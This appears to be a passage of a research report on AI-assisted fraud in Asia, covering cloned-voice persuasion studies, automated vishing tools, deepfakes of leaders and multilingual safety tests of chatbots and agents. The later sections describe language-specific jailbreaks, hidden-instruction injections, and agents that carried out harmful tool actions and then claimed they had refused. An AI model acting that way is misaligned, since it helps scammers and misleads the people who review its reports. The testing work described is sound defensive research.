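The persuasiveness ratings are partly circular, because someone who has decided to help the caller will probably also describe the caller as persuasive. The four qualities participants rated also rose and fell together. The comparison between scam stories is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the stories at random. The MasterCard, Gmail and donation scams all used the same five AI systems, yet the donation appeal did best by a wide margin.

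When a human stranger read the donation appeal, 32.6% of listeners said they would or might comply, close to the 36.1% for the sister's cloned voice. With about 110 listeners in each group, the gap could easily be chance. For a gang choosing between better voice software and a better pretext, the pretext looks like the better investment. This fits the Korean gangs' habit of replacing overused pretexts.

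If a synthetic voice is only as good as a human caller at getting people to comply, it would help a gang mainly by lowering costs or letting it call in new languages.

### Telling a machine from a person

Participants in the survey recognised AI voices as AI 70.3% of the time, but correctly identified human voices only 24% to 46% of the time. Much of that 70% therefore reflects general suspicion, since someone who called every voice AI would identify all the AI voices correctly. Frequent AI users were no better at the task than people who said they never used it.

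Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, found similar confusion in a much smaller experiment in February 2026. They wrote four short scam openings, about a bank, a tax office, a lottery and a television prize, and had two American men and two synthetic male voices read them in calm and urgent tones. 22 Americans judged all 16 clips. Six of the eight AI clips got more votes for "human" than for "AI", and five of the eight human clips got more votes for "AI".

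Listeners were right 37.5% of the time. Guessing at random would have made them right a third of the time, because they had three possible answers, including "uncertain", which the researchers always counted as wrong. The researchers describe the result as worse than chance, but that wrongly compares it with 50%. They also calculated d′, which deals better with a tendency to favour one answer. It compares how often listeners called an AI voice "AI" with how often they called a human voice "AI". A value of zero means that listeners can't tell the two apart, and the value in this experiment was about zero.

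Participants often said they had judged a voice to be human because of an "um", a pause or a breath, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Several listeners also took flat or very clear delivery as a sign of a machine, although some of the human speakers sounded flat. Many people sound stilted when they read a script into a microphone, which may be one reason the human clips did so badly. The experiment used only four voices, so another pair of speakers might have produced a different result.

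People were often confident when they were wrong. Nine of the 22 participants had taken security-awareness training, and they misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, only slightly fewer than the whole group's average of 10. Training people to listen for a robotic voice may therefore do some harm, because an AI voice that says "um" won't sound robotic to them.

This inability also undermines surveys that ask people about their own experience. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* cites a Starling Bank survey in which 28% of British adults said they had been targets of voice-cloning scams. Many of them can't have known whether they heard a cloned voice, another kind of synthetic voice or a real person on a bad line.

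### From a research system to rented software

ViKing, a research system from 2024, was the first widely cited demonstration that a machine could conduct an entire scam call. It phoned 240 people who were playing the secretary of an invented company and tried to get a secret from them, such as a password. Just over half revealed the secret. The rate was 77% among people told only to be professional and 33% among those who had watched a video warning about such calls.

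More than four-fifths said they had suspected a machine at once or after a few exchanges. Many must have given up the secret anyway, which is consistent with the later finding that a caller can persuade people without sounding human. But the secrets were fictional, and a secretary's job is to help callers. ViKing often paused for about two seconds before replying, and it sometimes interrupted people who were spelling out a password. Speech models have improved greatly since then, so those faults are weak evidence about current systems.

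Criminals can now buy products for making scam calls. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* describes one, called P1, that lets scammers steer a live call by playing prerecorded messages in an AI-generated voice. A person still chooses each message, but doesn't need the right accent or a steady voice.

The security company Group-IB found a more ambitious product, CallFlow, in Mexico. A language model posing as a bank employee named Carolina conducts the whole conversation. By default the software can make 30 calls at once, and managers can listen in. Group-IB learnt this from leaked code and the product's control panel, which showed campaigns against customers of several banks. It didn't report how much money the calls had brought in, and it sells protection against such tools, so it has an interest in making them sound formidable.

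### What an hour of calling costs

Heiding and colleagues estimate that scam calls made by people on American wages would lose US$27 an hour. Calls using Llama, OpenAI or Play.AI voices would also lose money, while those using Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs voices would make a profit of about US$1 to US$3 an hour. Building the system would cost US$16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time at US$62 an hour.

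The researchers say that a system using Gemini would need to call continuously for 282 days (6,768 hours) to recover this cost of US$16,120, which works out at about US$2.40 an hour. The figures for ElevenLabs (226 days) and Sesame (655 days) work out at about US$3 and US$1 an hour. These results are consistent with the stated range of hourly profits if the system makes one call at a time, 24 hours a day.

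No gang would use it like that, because few people answer a call from their bank at four in the morning. The Korean-speaking gang in Samut Prakan worked seven hours a day on weekdays. On that schedule, a single ElevenLabs line would take about three years to pay for itself, while a system with 30 lines, like CallFlow, would take about five weeks. The number of lines affects the payback time far more than the small differences between voices do, but a gang running 30 lines would also need enough phone numbers that telephone companies haven't blocked.

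The comparison with American wages is the least relevant part of the calculation for Southeast Asia. Redoing the calculation for a scam centre requires knowing how much money an hour of calling brings in, which can be estimated using an earlier study of phishing emails by the same group. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding and colleagues, 2026) used an American wage of US$34.55 an hour and a world average of US$2.25. Assuming the voice study used the same American wage, a human caller who loses US$27 an hour must bring in about US$7.55 an hour before wages.

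| Who makes the call | Assumed labour cost per hour | Profit or loss per hour |
|---|---|---|
| American on an average wage | US$34.55 | loss of US$27 |
| Worker on the world average wage | US$2.25 | profit of about US$5.30 |
| Captive whose upkeep costs US$10 per 12-hour shift | US$0.83 | profit of about US$6.70 |
| Best AI voice, on one line | none | profit of about US$3 |

The upkeep figure for a captive is a guess, and all the rows for human callers assume that the caller persuades Americans as well as an American would. That assumption is doubtful for many captives but reasonable for some workers in the Philippines, where English-language call centres are a major industry. The study's lead author, Fred Heiding, has also written that a Philippine worker earning about US$2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expects this to change in the coming years.

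On the same assumptions, the best voice costs about US$4.60 an hour to run. If that price halved, the voice would be as profitable as a worker paid US$2.25 an hour. But if victims handed over 40% less money, the best voice would make no profit, and a 14% fall would wipe out the profit of the weakest of the three profitable voices.

In the email study, by contrast, fully automated phishing was far more profitable than human work even at the world average wage. At the middle estimate of how many clicks lead to a theft, it earned US$98 an hour, against US$1.20 for human experts. A person needed about half an hour to research a target and write a message, and the model reduced this to a minute. Automation can't shorten a phone call in the same way, because victims don't talk any faster to a machine.

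Fortune (2025) reported that humanitarian experts expect AI to replace many of the workers trapped in scam centres, and that some centres already use it to write and send their first messages. The wage comparison suggests that AI will replace workers who type messages before those who make phone calls, except where callers' wages are high.

The best voice costs US$4.60 an hour to run, so it would save money wherever human callers cost more than that. The minimum wage is about US$7 an hour in South Korea and about US$1.50 in Bangkok, so a gang that has to match what its recruits could earn at home would gain more by automating calls in Korean than in Thai. This again assumes that an hour of calling brings in the same amount everywhere. Gangs that hold their workers captive don't have to match any wage.

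For the most lucrative scams, labour costs hardly matter. Suppose callers on US$7 an hour spend 200 hours finding and working on each person who pays. That costs US$1,400, less than 3% of the US$52,000 an average Korean victim loses to scammers impersonating officials. A boss who made that much per victim would want the most persuasive caller, whatever the caller costs.

### Voices in Asian languages and dialects

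All the experiments described so far used English, and the survey's stories were American. None of those stories involved a prosecutor threatening the listener with arrest. A MasterCard call may be a weak pretext in both the United States and Vietnam, but for different reasons, since many people in Vietnam pay by bank transfer. The finding that the story matters more than the voice probably holds elsewhere, but the percentages would almost certainly differ.

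There is little evidence on how well people detect fake speech in Asian languages. In a 2023 experiment by Kimberly Mai and others, listeners caught 73% of the fakes, with no difference between English and Mandarin, the two languages tested. Bhatti and colleagues incorrectly cite it as showing that people detect fake speech at close to chance in several languages. The result gives some support for applying English findings to Mandarin, but the voices used are now very old. There are no comparable figures for scam calls in Korean, Cantonese, Thai or Vietnamese.

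Synthetic voices in these languages are easy to obtain. Microsoft has sold all four for years, and Alibaba's CosyVoice models, which anyone can download, cover Korean, Cantonese and several regional forms of Chinese. Group-IB's *The Voice of Fraud* describes the company's experiment with the Singaporean broadcaster Channel News Asia, in which Group-IB cloned a journalist's voice using an online platform. This demonstration with one journalist doesn't show how many listeners would believe the clone, and suppliers may list a language even if native speakers wouldn't accept the voice on the phone.

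The likely errors differ by language, and many are in the text rather than the sound. Hong Kong people speak Cantonese but usually write in standard Chinese, which has different everyday words and grammar. A voice that reads standard written Chinese with perfect Cantonese pronunciation sounds like someone reading a letter aloud. The language model has to write the way people talk, and it may have been trained on much less text of that kind.

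In Thai, men usually end polite sentences with one particle and women with another. If the prompt doesn't specify whether a male or female voice will read the text, a male officer may use the women's particle. Vietnamese speakers choose words for "I" and "you" according to relative age and standing, so a caller has to guess the victim's age within the first sentence, or know it from a leaked list. Northern and southern speakers also pronounce some tones differently. A good current model can probably handle all this when its instructions are clear, but a gang whose managers speak none of these languages won't notice when it fails.

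Dialect matters less when a scammer poses as an official than when he poses as a relative. A supposed prosecutor can speak standard Seoul Korean to a victim in Busan without arousing suspicion, and speech companies have more recordings of that variety than of any other. A synthetic Seoul voice would also remove the accent that used to identify many callers as frauds. Someone posing as the victim's nephew needs to sound as though he grew up in Busan, which requires either a clone of the nephew's voice or a convincing local one. The voice is therefore easier to automate for official impersonation, though that scam requires more knowledge of institutions.

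Neil Kirk, a psychologist who led a study of AI voices at Abertay University in Scotland, warns that scams become far harder to detect when the voices mimic local accents. People may not expect a machine to have a local accent. The same could be true of a Busan accent or north-eastern Thai, but the effect may fade as listeners get used to machines with accents.

Bhatti and colleagues recommend repeating such experiments outside the United States with local scripts and voices. A Korean version could play people in Seoul and Busan the same fake prosecutor's script, read by a Seoul actor, a Korean speaker from north-eastern China or a synthetic voice. Comparing the three would show how much a synthetic voice helps a gang that can't recruit in South Korea, and whether it helps one that can.

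## The fake Singapore prime minister and other imitations of national leaders

Scammers can also imitate people known across a whole country, whereas most of the synthetic voices in those experiments did not imitate anyone specific. In 2026 a man in Singapore joined a Zoom call in which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong appeared to thank him for attending. He then sent the scammers at least S$4.9 million, or US$3.8 million according to South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam*.

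### A meeting about the Strait of Hormuz

The approach began with a WhatsApp message that carried a photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, and invited the victim to a meeting with the prime minister. An email in the same official's name then asked for urgent funding connected with the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The email came with a letter of guarantee, bearing the prime minister's signature, which promised that the government would repay the money within 15 business days. The victim also signed a non-disclosure agreement.

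The Singapore Police Force later obtained a recording of the call, which it describes in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The apparent participants included Singapore's president and prime minister, Canada's foreign minister, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, and representatives of Singapore's central bank, the asset manager BlackRock and Dubai's financial centre. The victim attended as one of the private-sector guests. The supposed officials gave a briefing on the strait, and the supposed prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance in closing remarks.

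A scammer posing as a lawyer then contacted the victim separately and persuaded him to pay. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* (Beltran, 2026) reports that he sent the money in a series of transfers to a company's bank account, which no longer exists. On 14 May the victim became uneasy and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, who knew of no such meeting.

The story was plausible to its audience. Singapore imports nearly all its fuel, so a crisis in the strait could prompt an emergency meeting, and a central bank and an asset manager could be expected at a meeting about funding. The scammers seem to have picked businesspeople who had dealt with officials before and would find a message from the cabinet's secretary unusual but not absurd. The non-disclosure agreement discouraged the victim from asking anyone else, as in the fake American lawyers' scam. The loan was implausible,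 because a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in reserves has no need to borrow S$4.9 million from a private person. Singapore's officials also don't write from Proton, a public email service.

The Singapore Police Force had described the same method, including the agreement and the virtual meeting, in a public warning on 6 May. The warning either didn't reach this victim or came too late. On 9 May the police charged three people with SIM-card offences linked to earlier, similar cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Malaysian Man And Singaporean Woman To Be Charged For Their Suspected Involvement* (2026) probably concerns two of them. The police suspect the man of using real customers' details to register extra phone lines, which were later used in impersonation scams.

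### Campaign money in the Philippines and state aid in Indonesia

Serquiña, in *Doctor loses P93M in Marcos deepfake video scam; 2 suspects nabbed*, describes a Philippine doctor who handed over 93 million pesos (about US$1.6 million) in a year in a scam that used a manipulated video of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. She said the suspects told her that politicians filing to run for office in 2024 needed funds, and that investors would receive dividends, starting at 20% to 30%, once the candidates won or after some time. They also gave her a bag, a watch and two vehicles, supposedly from the president. Police arrested two people in a coffee shop after they accepted marked money.

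Lawful campaign donations don't pay dividends, but Philippine candidates do rely on rich donors, and it is easy to believe that winners reward their backers. The timing also helped, since the candidate filing period comes only once every three years and gets heavy news coverage.

Other imitations of Marcos promoted trading platforms and needed less local knowledge. Vera Files' *Video of Marcos endorsing trading program with Elon Musk AI-manipulated* found that scammers made one video by altering news footage of him discussing the national budget. They linked it to a forged report from a well-known Philippine broadcaster. Another video came from a Facebook page managed from overseas. Dela Cruz's *CICC warns vs. fake PBBM investment promotion video* reports that the page had changed its name from "Deborah Webb" to one resembling that of a Manila newspaper.

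In Indonesia, police arrested a 25-year-old man, whom they call JS, over deepfake videos in which President Prabowo Subianto and the finance minister seemed to offer state aid to people in need. People who responded were told to pay an "administrative fee" before they could receive the money. Tribratanews' *Siber Bareskrim Polri Tangkap Penyebar Deepfake Presiden* (2025), a police news report, puts his takings at 65 million rupiah from about 100 people in 20 provinces. That averages about 650,000 rupiah (US$40) each, which is within the range of fees given in La Batu and Adhi's *Indonesians swindled by scams using President Prabowo deepfakes* (2025). Millions of Indonesian households receive some form of state aid, so the offer was believable, and the fee must have seemed small compared with the money promised.

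| | Singapore | Philippines | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | Short emergency loan to the government | Investment in election campaigns | State aid, released for a fee |
| Targets | Businesspeople who had dealt with officials | A wealthy doctor | People short of money |
| Other support for the story | Letter of guarantee, "lawyer" | Expensive gifts | Caption and a phone number |
| Known loss | US$3.8 million, one victim | US$1.6 million, one victim | US$4,000, about 100 victims |

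### What the faces added to the stories

The fake Singapore meeting was technically poor. The speakers' lips didn't match their words, all the speech came through a single account, and some backgrounds were distorted. The police concluded that the scammers had laid false speech over pre-recorded video. The officials on screen could therefore hardly have answered an unexpected question, which was the video's main weakness. The choice of a formal meeting hid this weakness, because a guest at a briefing by a president and a prime minister doesn't expect to interrupt.

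The victim had accepted the invitation before he saw any faces, and it was the "lawyer" who got him to pay. The video probably served as proof for a man who might otherwise have checked. It may also have been easy to reuse. The police describe several cases with the same kind of meeting, and little in the footage except the closing remarks had to change between victims.

A still picture of a politician can be enough to make a scam work. In July 2026 a Singaporean member of parliament described a resident who had lost more than S$1 million in two weeks to a fake police officer. AsiaOne's *$1m lost in 2 weeks* (2026) reports that the scammer used an MP's photo as his WhatsApp profile picture. This doesn't prove that the fake prime minister was unnecessary in the other scam, because the victims and stories differed, and nobody knows how many people each gang approached without success.

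In the Philippine case, the doctor said that the gifts won her trust. Most scammers couldn't afford to give away two vehicles, so the gifts made a link to the president more believable. A presidential spokeswoman said that anyone could tell from the speech that the man in the video wasn't Marcos. She had a political reason to say so, but if she is right, the gifts and the promised dividends must have persuaded the doctor more than the video did.

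The Indonesian videos worked more like advertising. La Batu and Adhi, journalists at the news agency AFP, found at least 22 TikTok accounts promoting the same fraud, and one fabricated video of Prabowo had 7.5 million views. His famous face attracted attention, and the scammers made their money from the fee. JS searched Instagram for "prabowo give away", downloaded a video that somebody else had posted, and added a caption and a phone number, so he didn't need a deepfake tool. The Indonesia National Police's English-language report *INP Transfer Deepfake Fraud Case to Prosecutors* (2025) nevertheless accuses him and another suspect, AMA, of creating such videos.

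None of these accounts contains evidence that the scammers used a language model. The Singapore police refer only to deepfake technology, and the Indonesian police say that AMA used AI to make videos. A model could have drafted the email, the agreement and the letter of guarantee, but a person could also have written them using an office template or the large amount of formal English that the Singapore government publishes. JS wrote captions for fellow Indonesians, so help with text would probably have made less difference to him than to a foreign gang starting to target Indonesians.

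### Singapore's orders to platforms

Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act lets the authorities order an online service to take specific steps against crime. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) announced the first such order, issued on 24 September 2025. The order required Meta to introduce measures within six days against Facebook adverts, accounts and pages that impersonated key government office holders. Meta could be fined up to S$1 million if it failed to comply without a reasonable excuse, and up to S$100,000 for each day the failure continued after a conviction, Malay Mail (2025) reported.

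The police then saw fewer fakes of the listed office holders on Facebook, but scammers switched to impersonating people the order didn't cover. A second order, of 27 January 2026, therefore extended to scams impersonating other individuals and required Meta to use enhanced facial recognition in Singapore, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. In October 2026 the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Fake Advertisements Of AI-Generated Police Officers* (2026) warned of Facebook adverts in which AI-generated police officers offered to recover scam victims' money. Facial recognition compares the face in an advert with a real person's, so it would have had nothing to match if those officers were invented.

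The Facebook orders also did not cover WhatsApp, email or Zoom, which the fake prime minister used. The government has since extended its orders beyond Meta, and the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) lists orders to Apple, Google and Meta among the measures behind a fall in scams.

The half-yearly figures make it hard to credit the orders with much of that fall. The table combines annual totals from The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026) with first-half figures from The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) and Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). The second-half figures are the annual totals minus the first-half figures.

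| Period | Scam cases | Losses (S$ million) | New measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 26,587 | 386 | |
| July–December 2024 | 24,914 | about 727 | |
| January–June 2025 | 19,644 | 500 | |
| July–December 2025 | 17,664 | 413 | Power to restrict victims' accounts, first order to Meta |
| January–June 2026 | 16,821 | 411 | Second order to Meta |

The steepest drop in cases came in the first half of 2025, before the first order. Losses in the first half of 2026 were 17.9% lower than a year earlier but almost the same as in the preceding six months. Cases in which scammers posed as government officials more than doubled in 2025, though the first order was in force for only the last three months of that year and didn't apply to phone calls. The orders may well have removed many impersonations of ministers from Facebook, but the national totals are too broad to show whether they did.

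Indonesia has relied more on prosecution. TikTok told AFP that it had removed one of the videos and the account behind it, but dozens more were still circulating after the arrests. Nasution and Annisa (2026), in *Pertimbangan Hukum Hakim Terhadap Pelaku Pengguna Manipulasi Informasi Elektronik*, examine a court ruling against a man, probably AMA, who made deepfakes of officials offering aid. No Indonesian law mentions deepfakes, so the judges extended a ban on manipulating electronic information to cover them. Nasution and Annisa want platforms to take down harmful deepfakes, but they object to the ruling because criminal law should define an offence before anyone is punished for it. That objection is less pressing for scams than for other deepfakes, because taking money by deception is already a crime.

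### Restricting a victim's own bank account

Nearly four in five scam cases in Singapore in the first half of 2025 involved victims who transferred the money themselves, according to Fintech News Singapore. Better passwords don't prevent such losses. Since 1 July 2025, the Protection from Scams Act has let the police order banks to restrict a likely victim's account for up to 30 days, according to MustShareNews' *Police can now restrict bank accounts of likely scam victims* (2025). The restrictions can cover transfers, cash machine use and credit. A police officer makes the decision and considers whether the person has already paid a scammer and is still in contact with one. The government calls the orders a last resort.

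The police have used the power sparingly. They had issued 12 orders and lifted one by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). That is fewer than one order for every 1,500 reported scams. They warn people far more often, and sent text-message alerts to more than 26,000 victims in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Infographic for ASCB 2025*.

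Police don't normally stop adults from putting their savings into a hopeless business or giving them to a lover who doesn't deserve them, so even 12 orders need a justification. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) described the law as aimed at "stubborn" victims who insist that they are not being scammed. These people have heard the warning and rejected it, and an officer overrules them without first going to court.

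The best reply is that a victim hasn't chosen what is about to happen. The man on the Zoom call agreed to lend money to his government, and no such loan existed. John Stuart Mill opposed most interference with people for their own good, but in *On Liberty* he allowed a passer-by to seize a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill would warn the man and let him decide, unless the man is too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

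Singapore's police have usually warned the victim already, so they need one of two further grounds to act. They could argue that the scammer has left the victim unable to think clearly. That is sometimes true, as with Koreans who shut themselves in motels on a caller's orders, but it is a dangerous general rule because an officer could treat any disagreement as evidence of unclear thinking. The safer ground is a fact that someone can check. For example, the real Secretary to the Cabinet can quickly confirm whether he asked for a loan. An officer can check much less when a victim wants to send money to a fiancé abroad or to an obscure investment fund, and should be slower to act.

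A person whose account is restricted by a mistaken order may miss the rent or lose a house purchase. A missed scam usually does more harm, because a restriction ends within weeks, whereas the money Singapore's police recovered in 2025, S$140.5 million, equalled only about 15% of that year's losses. This supports a short delay more than it supports blocking the whole account. In March 2026 the MP Kenneth Tiong asked about setting transaction limits or letting regular bill payments continue, so that victims needn't apply for each withdrawal. A limit on large payments to new recipients would stop most of the theft while leaving victims in control of their ordinary spending.

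Even a well-designed restriction depends on someone telling the police in time. Relatives often do, but the man who thought he was helping the prime minister had signed an agreement to keep quiet, so his bank was the most likely to notice the transfers.

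## Safety tests in many languages by government AI institutes

Police orders and account restrictions only help once a scam is under way, but a model's developer can act earlier by training the model to refuse to write the scam. If that training works better in English than in Korean, a gang that targets Koreans gets more help from the same model than one that targets English speakers. This raises locale-specific uplift even if the model's knowledge of Korea stays the same.

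AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, have looked for such gaps. Institutes and agencies from Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the EU ran two joint exercises. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the one on chatbots, which Singapore led. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the one on agents, which are models that can use tools, such as email or a payment service, to carry out a task in several steps. Singapore led the fraud part of that exercise.

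The tests took place before the reports were published. In February 2025, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced the chatbot exercise in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It published *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that July. Models have changed so much since then that the exercises are now more useful for learning how to test safeguards across languages than for judging how good the safeguards are.

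### Chat prompts in ten languages

Vij and colleagues tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models anyone can download, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. People in the participating institutes judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and not enabling harm.

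On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The rate was usually slightly higher in English, but the rates in all other languages were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English rate.

The gaps between languages were much wider for the trick prompts. Japan's institute found that these prompts worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. South Korea's institute counted 98 cases in which a trick worked only in Korean and 29 in which it worked only in English.

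Very little of this testing concerns scams. The closest category is non-violent crime, with 100 prompts, and its examples are money laundering and tax evasion. The Cantonese set left that category out, so the exercise provides no evidence on whether the models would help with fraud in Cantonese. The models also rarely replied in Cantonese. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. Such replies would be a poor basis for a phone script in Hong Kong, even if the model didn't refuse.

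Some answers were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the question. The Telugu annotator found answers so hard to read that they could count as safe, although the model hadn't refused. A model with better Telugu will understand more of these prompts and may comply with them.

### Fraud tasks for agents

Seah and colleagues tested two unnamed agents, a larger model that only its developer can run and a smaller one that anyone can download. They used nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. Each agent received 156 tasks per language, about half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information. Most of the tasks came from existing English benchmarks. The fraud category was broader than scams and included identity theft, unauthorised access and plagiarism. The tools were simulated, so the agents sent no real messages or payments.

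In 64 of the 77 fraud tasks, the user asked for something criminal, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. An agent that began the task and then stopped failed. In the other 13 tasks, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to someone else. The agent passed if it completed the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction. These 13 tasks measure whether a criminal can hijack a victim's agent, which has little to do with whether a model helps a scammer write to victims.

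On the fraud and leak tasks combined, the larger model passed 33% to 57%, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. The best results in the earlier chat exercise were around 99%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

The table shows the fraud results. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the results for the two groups of tasks or from the reported gap to English.

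| Language | All fraud tasks, larger model | All fraud tasks, smaller model | Criminal requests only, larger model | Criminal requests only, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 52% | about 39% | 56–58% | 44% |
| Kiswahili | 49% | 16% | 39% | 19% |
| Japanese | about 48% | about 30% | 53% | 33% |
| French | 44% | 45% | 48% | not given |
| Hindi | 44% | 27% | not given | not given |
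| Farsi | about 35% | about 24% | not given | not given |
| Korean | 34% | 22% | not given | not given |
| Mandarin | about 32% | about 25% | 38% | 28% |
| Telugu | not given | not given | not given | not given |

Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern by language across the whole exercise. The results for criminal requests come closer to a pattern, because the larger model refused these most often in English among the languages with separate figures. In Kiswahili, its combined pass rate of 49% was close to its English rate, but that figure includes resisting all 13 hidden instructions and refusing only 39% of criminal requests. The clearest exception to the English advantage is the smaller model, which passed more fraud tasks in French than in English.

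Many of the differences could be due to chance, because each agent did each task only once per language. With 77 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. France's institute saw agents refuse to write a deceptive email in English but not in French, and do the opposite when the wording changed slightly.

The Korean gap is better supported, because South Korea's institute compared the same tasks in both languages. Across both models and both types of risk, the agent passed in English but failed in Korean in 50 cases, and the reverse happened in nine. If language made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. Stricter annotators could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The agents tended to start work at once in Korean, whereas in English they more often asked a question first.

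Two odd failures recurred in Korean. Sometimes the agent warned that a task was harmful and then did it. At other times it used the harmful tool and then said it had refused, which would mislead anyone who read only its final message.

Both models wrote fluent Korean and adjusted their honorifics to the tone of the prompt, which a scammer posing as a prosecutor would need. But when a prompt said "currently", the models sometimes assumed a date several years in the past. This could make a script about South Korea's prosecutors out of date, because their office changed its name and powers in 2026.

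On criminal requests, results in Japanese were closest to those in English, at least for the larger model. Results in Mandarin were worse, and the Australian team that annotated them also found more confusion between plan and action. In one task that required Chinese names, the agents planned and replied in Chinese but gave the tools English values, so they completed only part of the task.

Some agents detected that the test wasn't real. One agreed to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number, describing the task as an exercise about a fictional character. That agent might refuse if the application form were real, but it might also comply if a criminal told it that a real form was fake.

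### Why a translated test can miss the scam

A translator can unintentionally change how harmful a request is. One English prompt in the chat exercise asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds innocent. Another prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's work, but the annotator who assessed the Cantonese answers applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had already expired.

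Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, on phishing and impersonation. In one, the agent must pose as customer service at Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, and send a customer to a fake website to change the PIN for M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile-money service. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. In another, the agent plays a salesperson who tells a customer which codes to dial to make a payment. Both agents did this in both languages, and the annotators marked the responses as failures. That verdict is debatable, since an honest salesperson might give the same instructions. Seah and colleagues don't report the agents' combined results on Kenya's ten tasks.

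The contrast between English and Telugu in the Safaricom task may come from a gap in the Telugu safeguards, or the agents may have failed to recognise the company names and therefore the scam. The translators spelled the names in Telugu script but did not replace them. Telugu speakers live mostly in southern India, where Safaricom has no customers, so no gang would run this scam there.

The Hindi translators went further and replaced Safaricom with Airtel, an Indian phone company, and M-Pesa with Airtel Money. They also changed some mentions of an IBAN, an international bank account number, to UPI, the Indian system for instant payments by phone.

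Adapting the Safaricom task for South Korea would take at least three changes. A customer called Grace Wanjiku, for example, would need a Korean name, with the surname first and a respectful title, because a clerk would not call a customer by her given name. A bank would have to replace Safaricom as the nearest match, since no Korean phone company runs a money service that most of the country relies on. The procedure would also have to change, because M-Pesa customers approve payments with a four-digit PIN, while Korean banks commonly also use a digital certificate or a one-time code. If a translator changed only the name, the task would test whether a model will deceive a Korean customer about a type of account she can't have.

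Changing all three makes the task realistic but harder to compare with the original. If a model refuses the Kenyan task but carries out the Korean one, its safeguards may be weaker in Korean, or its training data may have included more warnings about M-Pesa fraud than about fake Korean bank clerks. Testers could find out which by running the localised task in English as well as Korean. A model that helps in both languages doesn't recognise the scam, whereas one that helps only in Korean has weaker safeguards in that language.

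None of the fraud tasks that Seah and colleagues describe resembles the long scams in which callers pose as officials, which cost Koreans the most money. Someone who knows those cases would have to write new tasks, starting from what a fake court clerk asks for and how a real prosecutor's office behaves.

### When the judge is also a model

Human annotators read all the agents' work in this exercise, which is slow and expensive. Most safety tests instead use a judge model, a language model that grades the agent's work as pass or fail. Seah and colleagues compared the verdicts of two judge models with those of the annotators. The larger judge's verdicts differed from the annotators' in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller judge's in 23% to 41%. UK AISI gives averages of about 23% for the larger judge and 28% for the smaller. The smaller judge's developer says it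 supports only English, which probably made its verdicts less reliable.

On fraud tasks, the larger judge disagreed with people in about 9% of Korean cases, 10% of French cases and 12% of English cases, but in 27% of Hindi cases and 30% of Kiswahili cases. Australia reports 34% disagreement for Mandarin.

Some disagreements arose because the judges misread the request. For example, they classed as harmless a task that required the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. In other cases they understood the request but graded the response too leniently. When an agent started on a crime and then paused to ask the user a question, people failed it for having started, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. One judge noted that the agent had begun the task but still graded the response as an outright refusal. In the chat exercise, disagreements most often arose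 when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice. The judge often accepted these answers because of the warning.

A judge that was equally lenient in every language would still allow a fair comparison between languages. Japan's figures show that one judge wasn't.

| Criminal fraud requests | Passed by people | Passed by the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, English | 58% | 75% |
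| Larger model, Japanese | 53% | 63% |
| Smaller model, English | 44% | 61% |
| Smaller model, Japanese | 33% | 38% |

According to the human annotators, the larger model's pass rate was 5 points lower in Japanese than in English, and the smaller model's was 11 points lower. The judge's grades gave gaps of 12 and 23 points because it graded the English answers more leniently. A test that relied only on this judge would have more than doubled the apparent gap between the English and Japanese safeguards. In Mandarin, by contrast, both judges graded more strictly than the annotators.

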